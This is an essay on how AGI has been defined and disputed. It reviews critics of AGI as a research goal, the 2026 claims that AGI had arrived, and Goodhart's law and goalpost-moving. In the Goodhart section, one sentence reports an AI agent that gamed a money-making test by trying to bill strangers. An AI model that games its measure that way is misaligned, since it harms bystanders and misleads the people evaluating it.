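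Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025), in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, are concerned more with the use of AGI as the goal of a whole field than with the word itself. They argue that a shared term creates an illusion of consensus. Two laboratories can both say they are building AGI when one is trying to automate office work and the other to reproduce human learning, and the public may never hear what they disagree about.

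A vague goal also leads to poor science, because researchers can interpret almost any result as progress after the fact. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues list eight meanings of "generality" in machine learning, from the variety of tasks a system can do to how surprising its performance seems to people. Claims of generality make it especially easy to postpone decisions. A developer who sells a system for every purpose doesn't have to say what it is for, which leaves engineers without normal operating conditions in which to test it. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues call these postponed decisions "generality debt", because somebody has to make them eventually.

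Blili-Hamelin and colleagues also object that deciding which abilities count as intelligence involves social and political values, yet the decision falls mostly to the few companies that can afford the computing power. Money and fashion can also lead a field away from good ideas. For decades most researchers neglected the neural networks on which today's AI depends, while industry invested in expert systems, which follow hand-written rules. They therefore recommend pursuing many specific goals, using a wider range of methods, and giving more disciplines and communities a say.

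Defenders of AGI reply that a goal can be vague and still give direction. Medicine has no agreed definition of health, but doctors have made people healthier. *An Alternative Trajectory for Generative AI* (2026) argues for combining many specialised systems instead of building ever larger general ones, yet calls AGI a "useful reference point" because it describes the breadth of ability that the field has traditionally wanted. The goal has also produced useful research, such as the puzzles Chollet designed because he wanted a better definition of general intelligence.

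Blili-Hamelin and colleagues consider a version of this reply, in which researchers keep the goal but improve the definition. They accept that Google DeepMind's levels avoid some of the problems, and don't rule out that others could do better. But they answer that people usually want AGI to be a single vision that unites the field, which conflicts with having many goals, and that the word now encourages hype however carefully researchers define it. Goldfeder and colleagues add that AGI can misdirect developers by encouraging them to imitate people when machines could be more useful doing things people can't.

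Some of this also counts against the critics' own proposals. If the field must have one overall goal, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues suggest "supporting and benefiting human beings", which is no easier to measure than AGI. They would define that goal through democratic discussion, but people could define AGI the same way.

The comparison with medicine supports their main recommendation more than it supports the defenders. Doctors run trials to test whether a drug lowers blood pressure or prevents strokes, not whether it improves "health" in general, and can then argue about how much each result matters.

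A vague goal is most helpful when all its meanings lead to the same next step. When language models could barely hold a conversation, developers had a reason to improve their grasp of language under almost any definition of AGI. The definitions now lead to different work. A laboratory would focus on long-term memory to meet the checklist by Hendrycks and colleagues, on systems that can do paid work and eventually on robots to meet OpenAI's charter, and on specialised systems that learn quickly to follow LeCun and his co-authors. A laboratory with a limited budget has to choose among these, and it can't base that choice on the goal of building AGI alone.

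## The claims of 2026 that AGI has arrived

While some researchers were arguing for dropping the term, others claimed that AGI already existed. Four academics made this argument in *Nature* in February 2026. Jensen Huang of Nvidia said it on a podcast in March and repeated the claim in September, after OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had welcomed reporters to "the AGI era".

### Earlier claims

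People had made similar claims about the models of 2023. That March, Sébastien Bubeck and other Microsoft researchers published "Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence", based on their early access to GPT-4, which they called an early and incomplete version of AGI. According to *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), they explicitly claimed that language models have a form of general intelligence, citing as evidence GPT-4's ability to solve unfamiliar problems in mathematics, coding, medicine and law.

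In October 2023 Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig went further in an essay called "Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here". They argued that the leading language models already had generality, the most important part of AGI, and that people would one day recognise them as the first examples of AGI despite their many faults. GPT-4's later score of 27% on the checklist by Hendrycks and colleagues doesn't refute this, because Agüera y Arcas and Norvig were claiming breadth, not a high level of ability.

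### The comment in *Nature*

Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks made the most careful of the 2026 claims. Their comment article, "Does AI already have human-level intelligence? The evidence is clear", came out of a year of discussions at UC San Diego between specialists in philosophy, data science and linguistics. (Leon Bergen is not the Benjamin Bergen who ran the Turing tests with Jones at the same university.)

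Chen and colleagues define general intelligence as "having sufficient breadth and depth of cognitive abilities" (quoted in Salvaggio's 2026 *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought*). Breadth means abilities in several areas, such as mathematics, language, science, practical reasoning and creative work, and depth means strong performance in them. Clear examples show roughly what is sufficient. People have general intelligence, and a pocket calculator doesn't, however well it calculates. Chen and colleagues set no pass mark, and *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a summary on the philosophy website Daily Nous, quotes their view that "any exact threshold is inevitably arbitrary".

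Erika Johnson, writing for UC San Diego, explains that they do not require a generally intelligent system to be perfect, since human experts aren't. They also don't require it to master every kind of task, work the way a human brain does, or exceed human ability.

Chen and colleagues do not think any single test is decisive, so they sort the evidence into three levels. At the Turing-test level, a system can read, write and hold an adequate conversation. At the expert level, it wins gold medals in academic olympiads, solves PhD-level problems in several fields, and is competent at creative and practical reasoning. At the superhuman level, it makes revolutionary scientific discoveries. They consider the first two levels met, and do not require the third because hardly any human would reach it.

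The argument depends on judging people and machines by the same evidence. People judge whether someone else understands by what that person says and does, and Chen and colleagues see no reason to require more of a machine. But because models' abilities are uneven, the same exam result supports a weaker conclusion about a model than about a student. A student who wins an olympiad medal can almost certainly remember what happened yesterday, but GPT-5 could not.

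Such gaps may still be compatible with general intelligence. David Duffy, commenting on Daily Nous, compares language models to people with Korsakoff's syndrome, a severe memory disorder, and doesn't think such a deficit rules out general intelligence. Few people would say that a patient with amnesia has lost general intelligence, though an employer might be unable to give them their old job back.

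### How Chen and colleagues answer objections

One objection is that language models don't form goals of their own. Chen and colleagues concede that even agents usually act only when a user starts them, but they compare the models to the Oracle of Delphi, imagined as a system that answers accurately whenever asked. Such an oracle would be intelligent even though it never acted on its own initiative. Will Conner, another commenter, objects that a generally intelligent system plausibly must be able to form new goals in unfamiliar situations and adapt as it pursues them. The oracle example shows that a system can be intelligent without this ability, but not that it can be generally intelligent.

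Chen and colleagues answer the objection that the models have no bodies by arguing that people would ascribe intelligence to an alien who communicated only by radio, and that Stephen Hawking's paralysis did not diminish his intelligence. The philosopher Daniel Story pointed out that they start from the common definition of AGI as a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks that a human can, but later dismiss a requirement for motor skills as biased towards humans. A definition that refers to what humans can do is already biased in that way. They could reply that controlling a body isn't a cognitive task, but then they would have to say which tasks are.

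They also argue that false statements don't disqualify a model, because people have false memories and assert them confidently. A commenter, nikolasdi, replies that a philosophy professor can usually tell you which topics they are unsure about, while a model's errors are harder to predict. Walter Quattrociocchi, Valerio Capraro and Gary Marcus offer some evidence for this in the longer version of their *Nature* reply, which describes an experiment where people and models rated the reliability of news sources. The two groups often reached the same verdict, but when the evidence was thin or conflicting, people tended to hold back or lower their confidence, while the models answered firmly.

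The last objection is that children learn from far fewer examples than language models do. Chen and colleagues reply that a chess master who took ten years to reach a certain standard plays just as well as one who took a year. This is true of skill at chess, but the faster learner is more intelligent by Chollet's definition of intelligence, so their reply works only for readers who already reject that definition.

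### Whether behaviour is enough

The philosopher Tim Maudlin rejects the definition altogether. He imagines an enormous look-up table that lists a sensible reply to every possible typed conversation. A program that only looked up the right entry could perform any task that people do through a keyboard, yet nobody would call it intelligent. Good answers are therefore not sufficient for intelligence.

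No one could build the table, because covering every sequence of just 30 words from a vocabulary of 1,000 would take 10^90 entries, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Maudlin thinks this doesn't matter, because his example is about what the word means. He is right about that, but the size does matter for what we can conclude about a real model. A language model is far too small to store a prepared answer to every question, so when it solves a new problem it must be doing something other than looking up the answer.

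His better argument is that human-sounding text is weaker evidence of intelligence when it comes from a language model, because engineers trained the model on huge amounts of human writing to produce text like it. In the same way, a shopper can usually recognise a real apple at a glance, but should look more closely after learning that skilled people have been making convincing fakes. Salvaggio makes a similar complaint, that it is circular to use the same tests to build a system and to evaluate it. He makes an exception for code, which either runs or doesn't. The same exception could cover proofs that software can check, because sounding like a proof doesn't make an argument valid.

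Alfredo Vannacci's objection, *AI and the human mind* (2026), also appeared in *Nature*. He argues that people have to infer intelligence in each other because nobody fully knows how human minds work. Engineers do know how language models work, he says, and their training to predict the next token is enough to explain their behaviour. To establish AGI, he would want evidence of behaviour that this mechanism can't fully explain.

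No computer could meet this standard, since every computer's behaviour follows from its mechanism, whether or not it is intelligent. Yet Vannacci says that AGI may be possible in principle. He also overstates how much the mechanism explains. Knowing that a model learned to predict text doesn't explain why it can solve one geometry problem and not another. Leon Bergen says of the models' success, "we do not understand why we were successful".

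Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus agree that behaviour can mislead. They give the example of pigeons that learned to pick out photographs with people in them, even among pictures they had never seen. This did not mean that the birds could reason flexibly about anything else. But they mainly object that Chen and colleagues weakened the term "AGI", which originally meant robust competence across a wide range of unfamiliar tasks. They argue that nobody has shown that current systems meet that original standard. They say the models lack persistent goals, have difficulty with long tasks, and need people to set up and correct their work.

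The complaint about reliability is strong, and the failures of the shop-running agents support it. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus are less convincing on history. They treat economic definitions as a later redefinition, but Gubrud's original standard was already about replacing people in industrial and military work. They also cite a 2025 estimate that AI will raise productivity by no more than 0.66% over ten years. This is weak evidence for their purpose because it is a forecast, and companies can take years to make use of a technology that already works.

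Other readers accepted much of the evidence but not the label. *Turing cycles* (2026) objects that Chen and colleagues move from "general intelligence" to "artificial general intelligence" as if the two meant the same, and argues that the larger problem is the question they chose. Duraisamy (2026), in *Artificial [jagged/operational] General Intelligence is here*, prefers a qualified term for systems that are expert at many cognitive tasks but uneven. He judges these systems by what they accomplish, and notes that nobody requires physicists to win a Nobel Prize before calling them intelligent.

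### Huang's billion-dollar company

Huang's first claim came in an interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, released on 22 March 2026. Fridman proposed defining AGI as a system that could do Huang's job, which meant starting, growing and running a successful technology company worth more than $1 billion. He asked whether that was five, ten or twenty years away. Jacobs (2026), in *"We've achieved AGI," says Nvidia CEO, but his own examples suggest otherwise*, quotes Huang as replying "I think it's now" and "I think we've achieved AGI".

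Huang then explained to Fridman, "You said a billion, and you didn't say forever." People were already using agents to launch social applications, he said, and one of these might suddenly succeed. He added that many people use such a product for a couple of months before "it kind of dies away", and put the odds of 100,000 of those agents building Nvidia at "zero percent".

This is a much easier standard than Fridman's. An agent could create an application briefly worth $1 billion without running a company well, and with enough agents trying, one might succeed by luck, as in Suleyman's test. Fridman had also introduced the question in terms of Huang's own job, and Huang's "zero percent" means he did not think the agents could do it. Kahn (2026), in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says 'We've achieved AGI.'*, contrasted the claim with the lack of a universally accepted definition and with recent research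 papers that said AGI had not been achieved.

### Brockman and Huang after Astra

Brockman was more cautious than Huang in the spring. According to R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI*, he described himself as "basically 70 to 80% there" and expected AGI within a couple of years. He said it would still be jagged, but AI would be able to do almost any intellectual task people do on a computer.

OpenAI released Astra on 3 September. When reporters at the briefing asked whether it might mark the arrival of AGI, Brockman answered, "I think it might be about this model," and ended with "Welcome to the AGI era." Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra qualified.

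Brockman acknowledged that the term is vague. *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026) reproduces a report by The New Stack in which he called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing". Asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, he said that the term no longer had a contractual role and was now a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Before the contract terms changed in April, a formal declaration could have cost Microsoft money. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the launch, Brockman praised Turing for replacing an undefined question with an operational one, and agreed that the meaning of AGI was still unsettled.

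Huang posted "AGI has arrived" on 6 September. His post also mentioned that OpenAI had used more than 100,000 Nvidia processors to train Astra, and Revell (2026), in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*, reports that another 400,000 were on the way. TechRadar's *Jensen Huang once again declares that 'AGI has arrived'* points out the sales pitch and adds that Huang had recently dismissed the term as effectively meaningless. His commercial interest is a good reason to ask for evidence from other sources, though it doesn't make the claim false.

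Roytburg (2026), in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*, wrote that the market didn't care. If people expected AI to make them much richer within a few years, they would save less and borrow more today, which would push up real interest rates (rates after inflation). But calm markets are only evidence about what investors expect from AI, and a generally intelligent system could still take many years to change the economy.

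### The AGI Society's examination

On 10 September the AGI Society, a research association linked to the field's main conference, published its examination of both September claims. It quoted Brockman as saying, "For me personally, I do think we're there." The society found that neither he nor Huang had given a definition, test or threshold. It added that no test of AGI is generally accepted, so it assessed Astra against many of the tests researchers have proposed.

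For some of these tests, the only evidence came from earlier models. One is the Lovelace Test, in which a system has to create something its designers can't explain by how they built it. Most of the direct evidence on Astra was benchmark scores, many reported by OpenAI.

| Benchmark | Astra's score |
|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 (very hard mathematics) | 97.6% |
| OSWorld 2.0 (using a computer) | 72.6% |
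| Agents' Last Exam | 59.3% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 57.9% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | 57.2% |
| AutomationBench | 41.4% |

The percentages aren't comparable, because the tasks differ in difficulty. Still, Brockman predicted in the spring that AGI would handle almost any intellectual task that people do on a computer, and Astra failed more than a quarter of the tasks on OSWorld 2.0. Those tasks may be harder than ordinary office work, so the score doesn't prove that Astra falls short of his description, but it does mean that he needed more evidence than he gave.

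The society also warned against combining the achievements of different systems. The proposed Navier–Stokes solution, for example, came from an internal model more capable than Astra. Both models' abilities could count as evidence that OpenAI has built AGI, but the internal model's abilities can't count as evidence that Astra is AGI.

### Responses from Marcus and others

Marcus answered Huang within hours. Forrester quotes him as saying Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions" and was attempting "a takeover of a scientific question by corporate fiat". *On Progress Toward AGI* also quotes his complaint about the launch, that enthusiasts but not sceptics got to try Astra early. He expected opinions to cool once more people had used it.

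Toby Walsh predicted in Information Age's *OpenAI says the AGI era is here* that people would find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't, and said he would "eat my hat" if nobody did. Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, told the same publication that OpenAI's own definitions of AGI exposed serious flaws in the claims about Astra. Forrester wrote in a headline that AGI has arrived but is "just barely competent".

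In October, *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) went further than any of these critics and argued that AGI is impossible, because building it would mean modelling a kind of system that mathematics can't adequately model. The essay discusses the objections that brains are physical and therefore computable, and that rising benchmark scores show machines gradually acquiring general abilities. Even if its claim about mathematics is right, developers might produce general intelligence without modelling a brain. They trained today's language models on text without writing down equations for how people think.

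### Disagreements about the model and about the word

When two people disagree about whether a model is AGI, it helps to ask them both how it will do on a specific task. If their predictions differ, they disagree about what the model can do, and someone can run the test. If their predictions match, they disagree about what "AGI" means, and more testing won't help.

Much of the argument over the *Nature* comment is about how to define intelligence. Salvaggio accepts that language models do many useful things and can write working code, but denies that this makes them intelligent. Maudlin would not call a system intelligent on the basis of its answers alone, however good. Huang's March claim was also mainly about definition, since few sceptics would dispute his view that 100,000 agents couldn't build Nvidia.

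People can also agree on whether a system is AGI while disagreeing about the definition. *A bad definition of AGI* accepts that neither GPT-4 nor GPT-5 is truly AGI, but calls Hendrycks and colleagues' checklist "very broken" because the checklist relies on human-centred theories of the mind.

Other disputes are about how the models perform. Researchers can measure how often a model invents facts, whether it detects when evidence is weak, and how long it can work without someone correcting it. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus expect failures in unfamiliar situations to be common, and Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 are some evidence against that expectation, at least for games. Walsh's prediction involves both kinds of disagreement. Someone can look for a simple task that Astra fails, but Chen and colleagues would not regard one such failure as decisive, because they don't require a system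 to be good at everything.

Even researchers who use the same scale can report its ratings differently. *What General Intelligence Requires* (2026) correctly states that Morris and colleagues rated the leading models of 2023 as Emerging AGI, while *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* says they rated the models as "Competent" narrow AI.

The table applies the main definitions to Astra, the model behind the September claims. "Not tested" means that nobody appears to have published the necessary trial with Astra. "Not decidable" means that no trial could settle the matter until someone completes the definition.

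| Definition or test | Verdict on Astra | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Turing's imitation game | Not tested | GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 passed it |
| Coffee test | Not tested | Astra would need a robot |
| Robot student test | Not tested | It takes a robot and several years |
| Nilsson's employment test | Not tested | Existing trials cover small samples of work |
| Einstein test | Not tested | It needs a new model that has never read about relativity |
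| Metaculus's "weakly general AI" | Not tested | There is no known attempt at *Montezuma's Revenge* |
| Metaculus's "general AI system" | Not tested | One condition is assembling a model car |
| Eight of Marcus and Brundage's ten tasks | Not met | In September, Marcus knew of no AI that had done even one |
| Legg–Hutter formula | Not decidable | Nobody can compute the score, and it has no pass mark |
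| ARC Prize's definition | Not tested | It covers any human skill, and the evidence covers games |
| Competent AGI on Google DeepMind's scale | Not decidable | The scale has no agreed list of tasks |
| 100% on the checklist by Hendrycks and colleagues | Not tested | Weak long-term memory makes a pass unlikely |
| OpenAI's charter | Not decidable | "Most" work has no agreed unit or weights |
| Chen and colleagues' breadth and depth | Met | By their standard, weaker models had already met it |
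| Fridman's billion-dollar company | Not tested | No published trial has come close to this scale |
| Suleyman's million-dollar test | Not tested | Earlier agents earned little or nothing |
| Suleyman's general definition of ACI | Not decidable | "Complex" goals and "minimal" oversight have no fixed meaning |
| Transformative AI | Not met | No change as large as the Industrial Revolution has happened |
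| High-level machine intelligence (2017 wording) | Not met | People still do many tasks better, especially physical ones |
| Amodei's powerful AI | Not decidable | "Smarter than a Nobel Prize winner" comes with no test |
| Superhuman adaptable intelligence | Not decidable | The definition gives no required speed of learning |

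## Why no test has settled the question

Even if researchers ran every trial in the table that has no published result for Astra, they still wouldn't know which row should decide whether Astra is AGI. People have offered several explanations for this, and the tests already tried provide some evidence for and against each.

### One word for several quantities

The definitions may measure different things. OpenAI's charter concerns paid work, Hendrycks and colleagues profile a system's abilities, and Chollet measures how efficiently a system learns. J. E. Aguilera Briones, a postdoctoral researcher, argues in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* that these are separate quantities rather than competing estimates of one. Subasioglu and Subasioglu (2025) similarly suggest in *From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)* that the definitions may answer different questions that use the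 same word.

Musser quotes three researchers who seem to disagree about today's systems. Agüera y Arcas thinks AGI arrived with language models, because people could ask them to do an open-ended range of things. Joscha Bach, another AGI pioneer, thinks a truly intelligent system would learn better than people do from far less reading. Goertzel has used Astra and finds that it works faster than he does but does nothing he couldn't do himself, and that it lacks a creative spark. All three could be right, because Agüera y Arcas is talking about breadth, Bach about learning and Goertzel about originality.

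The choice of definition matters less for people, whose abilities tend to rise and fall together. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher, thinks that if AI had progressed smoothly from the level of a mouse to that of a chimpanzee and then a human, it might have met all the definitions at roughly the same time. Its abilities developed unevenly instead, so it could meet one definition long before the next. The definitions could still agree in the end, because a system with no weak points would satisfy most of them.

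Psychologists have tried to avoid the problem by defining intelligence as whatever the tests measure. Notes from the Circus' *Intelligence Is Not a Quantity* quotes Edwin Boring, who wrote in 1923 that "intelligence is what the tests test". He offered this as a narrow starting point for discussing the tests. Taken literally, his definition would mean there are as many kinds of intelligence as there are tests.

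The same essay criticises the assumption that intelligence lies on a single scale, which the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner made when he compared GPT-4 to a smart high-school student. The checklist by Hendrycks and colleagues supports this criticism. GPT-4 scored eight out of ten for general knowledge but zero for storing long-term memories, and a student who couldn't store long-term memories couldn't keep up at school.

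But having several quantities to measure doesn't explain why people care which one is called AGI. People measure height and weight separately without arguing about which is a person's real size.

### A term of praise

In 1956 the philosopher W. B. Gallie described a class of "essentially contested concepts", such as democracy and art. People who use these words competently keep disagreeing about what they apply to, because the words evaluate as well as describe. Someone who values majority rule and someone who values minority rights may agree on the facts about a country but disagree about how democratic it is.

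Calling something intelligent also praises it, and *Unsocial Intelligence* attributes the lack of an agreed definition to conflicting values. Aguilera Briones finds that the concept of intelligence has several of the features Gallie ascribed to essentially contested concepts, but leaves open whether it has them all. One of Gallie's conditions is that the rival parties recognise a shared example. LeCun and his co-authors deny that even humans, the obvious candidate, have general intelligence.

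If Gallie's account applies, we would expect people to keep disagreeing after they agree on the facts. According to Aguilera Briones, this happened in 2023 with the "Sparks" paper, when people largely agreed on what GPT-4 could do but not on whether it counted as general intelligence. Salvaggio's reply to Chen and colleagues followed the same pattern in 2026.

Conflicting values explain why people argue about the term AGI, but people can still agree on a test when they have a practical reason to. People with very different ideas of intelligence can forecast the same Metaculus question because they accept its conditions for the purpose of forecasting. OpenAI and Microsoft were negotiating over money, and they could settle their terms without agreeing on what deserves the name AGI.

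### Vague edges

The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving has compared reaching AGI to driving to the Bay Area, the region around San Francisco. The region has no sharp boundary, but a driver setting out from Los Angeles doesn't need one. When the driver reaches the outskirts, people may disagree about whether the trip is over, but they won't once the driver is in the middle of San Francisco. If AGI is vague only in this way, disagreement about whether it has been reached should fade as systems improve.

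Toner calls AGI a "fuzzy cloud". She agrees that the vagueness did little harm when every system was far from AGI, because the term still usefully pointed towards something much more capable and general. She thinks today's systems are inside the cloud, past some people's definitions and well short of others'. One person may use "AGI" to mean OpenAI's o3 model with tools, and another to mean a system that could run civilisation without people.

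In the latest AI Impacts survey, the median forecast is that AI will be able to do every task by 2042 and every occupation by 2098. If those dates mark the start and end of the period in which AI might be said to reach AGI, that period would begin in 16 years and last 56, though the wording of the questions probably exaggerates its length.

The comparison with driving also assumes that progress towards one definition of AGI is progress towards the others. Astra came much closer to meeting ARC Prize's definition by learning unfamiliar games, but this brought it no closer to making coffee in a stranger's kitchen. Irving's comparison works better for extremely capable systems. Few people would object to calling a system AGI if it could learn any skill and do any job, although Maudlin might, because he doesn't accept good answers as sufficient for intelligence.

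### Developers who aim at the test

Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, is the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. For example, a school can raise its exam results by drilling pupils on past papers, but the results then become a less accurate measure of what the pupils know.

A hypothetical benchmark has 100 puzzles that represent a much larger class. A model solves 40 of them and about 40% of the whole class, so its score is a good estimate of its wider ability. The developer then trains it on thousands of puzzles like those in the benchmark. The model now solves 90 of the 100 but only 45% of the whole class, so its score overstates its wider ability.

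Chollet describes this effect in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, though he doesn't name Goodhart. He writes that the winning models in contests on the website Kaggle are often too specialised to use on the real problem behind the contest. His own first benchmark had the same trouble when Cognizant's tiny model solved most of its public puzzles. An AI agent can also exploit a measure during the test, as one of Bottleneck Labs' agents did when it tried to make money by billing strangers.

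Subasioglu and Subasioglu think the problem affects every test of what a system can currently do. A score reflects both the system's capacity and its exposure to relevant material, and outsiders can't separate the two because they don't know what the system was trained on. A model may also score low only because its training didn't cover the subject.

Goodhart's law applies only to a measure that was once good. Turing's game may never have been a good measure of intelligence, since even ELIZA, which wasn't designed to pass it, fooled interrogators in 23% of Jones and Bergen's games. The law also can't explain disagreements over definitions that developers can't optimize for. For example, the Legg–Hutter formula hasn't settled the question, even though its score can't be computed and so developers can't train a model to raise it.

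### Moving the goalposts

People may also reject a test because a machine has passed it. The writer Pamela McCorduck, whom Chollet quotes, described a "chorus of critics" who responded to each new success with "that's not thinking". This is known as the AI effect. According to Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence*, the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter has argued that people redraw the boundary of real intelligence to keep humans special. A friend of the article's author said that most people in 1995 would have considered today's systems as intelligent as humans, or even more so.

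Critics reasonably reply that a machine's success can expose a weakness in the test. Chollet points out that nobody is born knowing how to play chess, so a person who plays well must have used a general ability to learn it. Deep Blue's engineers built the skill into the machine. Playing chess well had been reasonable evidence of intelligence in people, but researchers were wrong to assume that it would also be evidence of intelligence in a machine.

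*AI Evaluation* (2014) describes the AI effect similarly: people often stop regarding a task as an AI problem once a machine has done it without full intelligence. *Human-Level Intelligence or Animal-Like Abilities?* (2017) even calls moving the goalposts a positive development, citing speech and vision systems, some of which worked reasonably well without the understanding researchers had originally thought those tasks required.

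Enthusiasts can make the opposite mistake of treating every success as a step towards general intelligence. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus called this the "first-step fallacy", and his brother Stuart compared it to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon. *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021) repeats the comparison, and its examples include Deep Blue and GPT-3. The comparison suits Deep Blue much better than GPT-3, because Deep Blue led to no general system, while GPT-3's successors can do far more kinds of work.

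In *Summits and Goalposts*, gus1365199 borrows a distinction from the philosopher Imre Lakatos to tell a justified change of standard from an excuse. When Uranus strayed from its predicted orbit, astronomers proposed an unseen planet and calculated where to look, and Johann Galle found Neptune there. Defenders of an Earth-centred universe, by contrast, kept adding circles to their model to fit observations they already had. On this view, a revised standard is legitimate if it comes with an explanation of what was missing and a new prediction that could turn out wrong.

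gus1365199 thinks the ARC-AGI series passes this test, because each version specifies in advance which abilities models still lack. The essay appeared when leading models scored below 1% on version 3, and Astra has since saturated that version on one of its two harnesses. The argument survives, since the foundation had said from the start that saturation would not prove AGI. Critics would have a better case if the foundation now changed the standard without finding new tasks that ordinary people can do and Astra can't.

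Marcus and Brundage published their ten tasks long before Astra's release, so the tasks also meet Lakatos's standard fairly well. Walsh's promise to eat his hat meets it less well, because he didn't name the trivial tasks that Astra would fail or set a date by which he would concede.

Standards can also become easier. Musser observes that researchers used to redraw the boundary between people and machines to keep them apart, whereas AI companies now try to erase it. On Fridman's podcast, Huang replaced the task of running a billion-dollar company with the easier one of creating a company that might soon fail. Commercial interest might explain why standards become easier, but the AI effect can't.

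### Who gains from the answer

Hanna and Bender argue that definitions of AGI vary mainly to suit the economic arrangements of those trying to build it, or the beliefs of fringe ideologies. OpenAI has been able to raise money for AGI research without an agreed definition of AGI. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) reports that the company raised up to $40 billion in April 2025, at a valuation of $300 billion, with the explicit aim of funding this research.

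Aguilera Briones notes that a company can gain by saying AGI is near when it wants investment and far away when it wants to avoid regulation. A vague definition lets it make both claims. A clause in the contract between OpenAI and Microsoft gave the two companies opposite financial interests in whether AGI was declared, and Brockman spoke of the "AGI era" only after that clause had gone. The timing is consistent with a financial motive, but by then he also had a much better model to talk about.

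Commercial interests can't be the original cause of the disagreement, however. Chollet cites a 1986 study in which two dozen prominent psychologists, none of whom were selling AI systems, all gave somewhat different definitions of intelligence. Legg and Hutter's collection of more than 70 definitions also predates the current AI boom. Commercial interests make the disagreement harder to resolve, because some of the people best placed to write a precise definition benefit from vagueness.

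### A framework for judging definitions

In June 2026 Aguilera Briones proposed a framework for assessing the definitions themselves. It is meant to help a government or standards body decide whether a definition could support a public verdict on a system. It rates each definition low, partial or high on five criteria.

| Criterion | What earns a high rating |
|---|---|
| Operational test | Other people can repeat the procedure and get the same result |
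| Generality | The system must succeed across a fixed set of different domains, or in conditions nobody prepared it for |
| Autonomy | The definition makes clear whether the system has to act on its own; either answer is acceptable |
| Standard of comparison | The reference class or threshold is precise enough to test |
| Stability | Any changes are on record, apply only to future results, and leave old results interpretable |

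The framework doesn't add up the ratings, because a total would hide what people disagree about. A separate audit records who wrote the definition, who gains from a verdict, who certifies that a system has passed, whether outsiders can check or appeal the decision, and who may change the rules. These facts don't affect the ratings, because a company's definition can be precise even if the company shouldn't be the one to apply it.

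Aguilera Briones rated five types of definition and then used them to judge the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The evidence came from 2024 and 2025.

| Type and example | Test | Generality | Autonomy | Comparison | Stability | Does it support the claim? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Performance: beats people at most cognitive tasks | Partial | Low | Low | Low | Low | Yes, if the chosen tasks are broad enough |
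| Economic: OpenAI's charter | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial | Undecided without evidence of AI replacing workers |
| Levels: Google DeepMind's grid | Partial | High | High | Partial | Partial | No |
| Psychological: Hendrycks and colleagues' checklist | High | High | Partial | High | Partial | No |
| Learning: Chollet's definition and ARC-AGI | High | High | Partial | High | Partial | No |

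The claim could be certified only under the performance-based definition, which had the lowest ratings. Aguilera Briones explains that the claim sounds strong because it combines two standards. Like the checklist, it refers to a well-educated adult, but it counts success on a selection of tasks, whereas the checklist requires the adult's whole range of abilities.

The ratings deserve less trust than the questions behind them. The framework comes from a preprint by a single author, who chose the definitions, wrote the criteria and did all the scoring. Nobody has tested whether other scorers would agree. The author admits this and discloses a professional interest in the idea, which is part of a wider research programme on how countries can govern AI by their own standards.

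The performance-based definition is also the author's reconstruction of a common argument. It leaves the tasks and the reference class open, so its low ratings are unsurprising. A published proposal such as Chen and colleagues' might have rated higher. The high rating for Chollet's test depends on the ARC-AGI benchmarks, since nobody can compute his full definition. The verdict on his test is also out of date, because it relied on a best competition score of 24% on ARC-AGI-2, which Claude Opus 5 has since far surpassed.

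### Choosing a definition for a purpose

The framework draws on explication, a method the philosopher Rudolf Carnap described in 1950 for replacing a loose everyday concept with a more precise one that suits a stated purpose. "Warm" is good enough for talking about the weather, but a physicist needs temperature, which people can measure and use in laws. Physicists can use the concept of temperature without proving that it is what "warm" always meant.

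Carnap wanted the replacement to be similar to the old concept, exact, fruitful and, where possible, simple, but these aims can conflict. The reported $100 billion threshold for AGI was fairly exact but had little to do with general intelligence. The Legg–Hutter formula is mathematically precise and closer to the ordinary idea, but an examiner can't use it to decide whether Astra passes.

If Carnap is right, people should ask what they need a definition of AGI for, instead of which definition is true. The parties to a contract, for example, need a verdict both will accept. Forecasters need something they can track over time, even if it captures only part of intelligence. A regulator looking for early warning of danger should accept some false alarms, but a court deciding who owes money shouldn't. Aguilera Briones says the ratings would have to change for purposes such as forecasting or early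 warning.

Todd also says the purpose of definitions is to help people identify important concepts. Toner suggests naming the milestone that matters in each case. Someone worried about runaway progress could watch for fully automated AI research, and someone worried about lasting job losses could watch for AI as adaptable as people. A third milestone is AI that no longer needs people to supply its energy and chips. Each milestone still needs a test, but describing it makes it easier to see what the test should include.

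Suleyman did something similar when he said his million-dollar test was meant to show whether AI could have a meaningful effect on the world. By Carnap's standard, people should judge the test by how well it shows this, not by whether profit is a kind of intelligence.

Carnap's method provides no way to choose between purposes. An employer and a psychologist might adopt different precise definitions and reach opposite verdicts on Astra without contradicting each other. Both could still want the name AGI for their own definition, and no measurement of Astra would settle which definition should have it.
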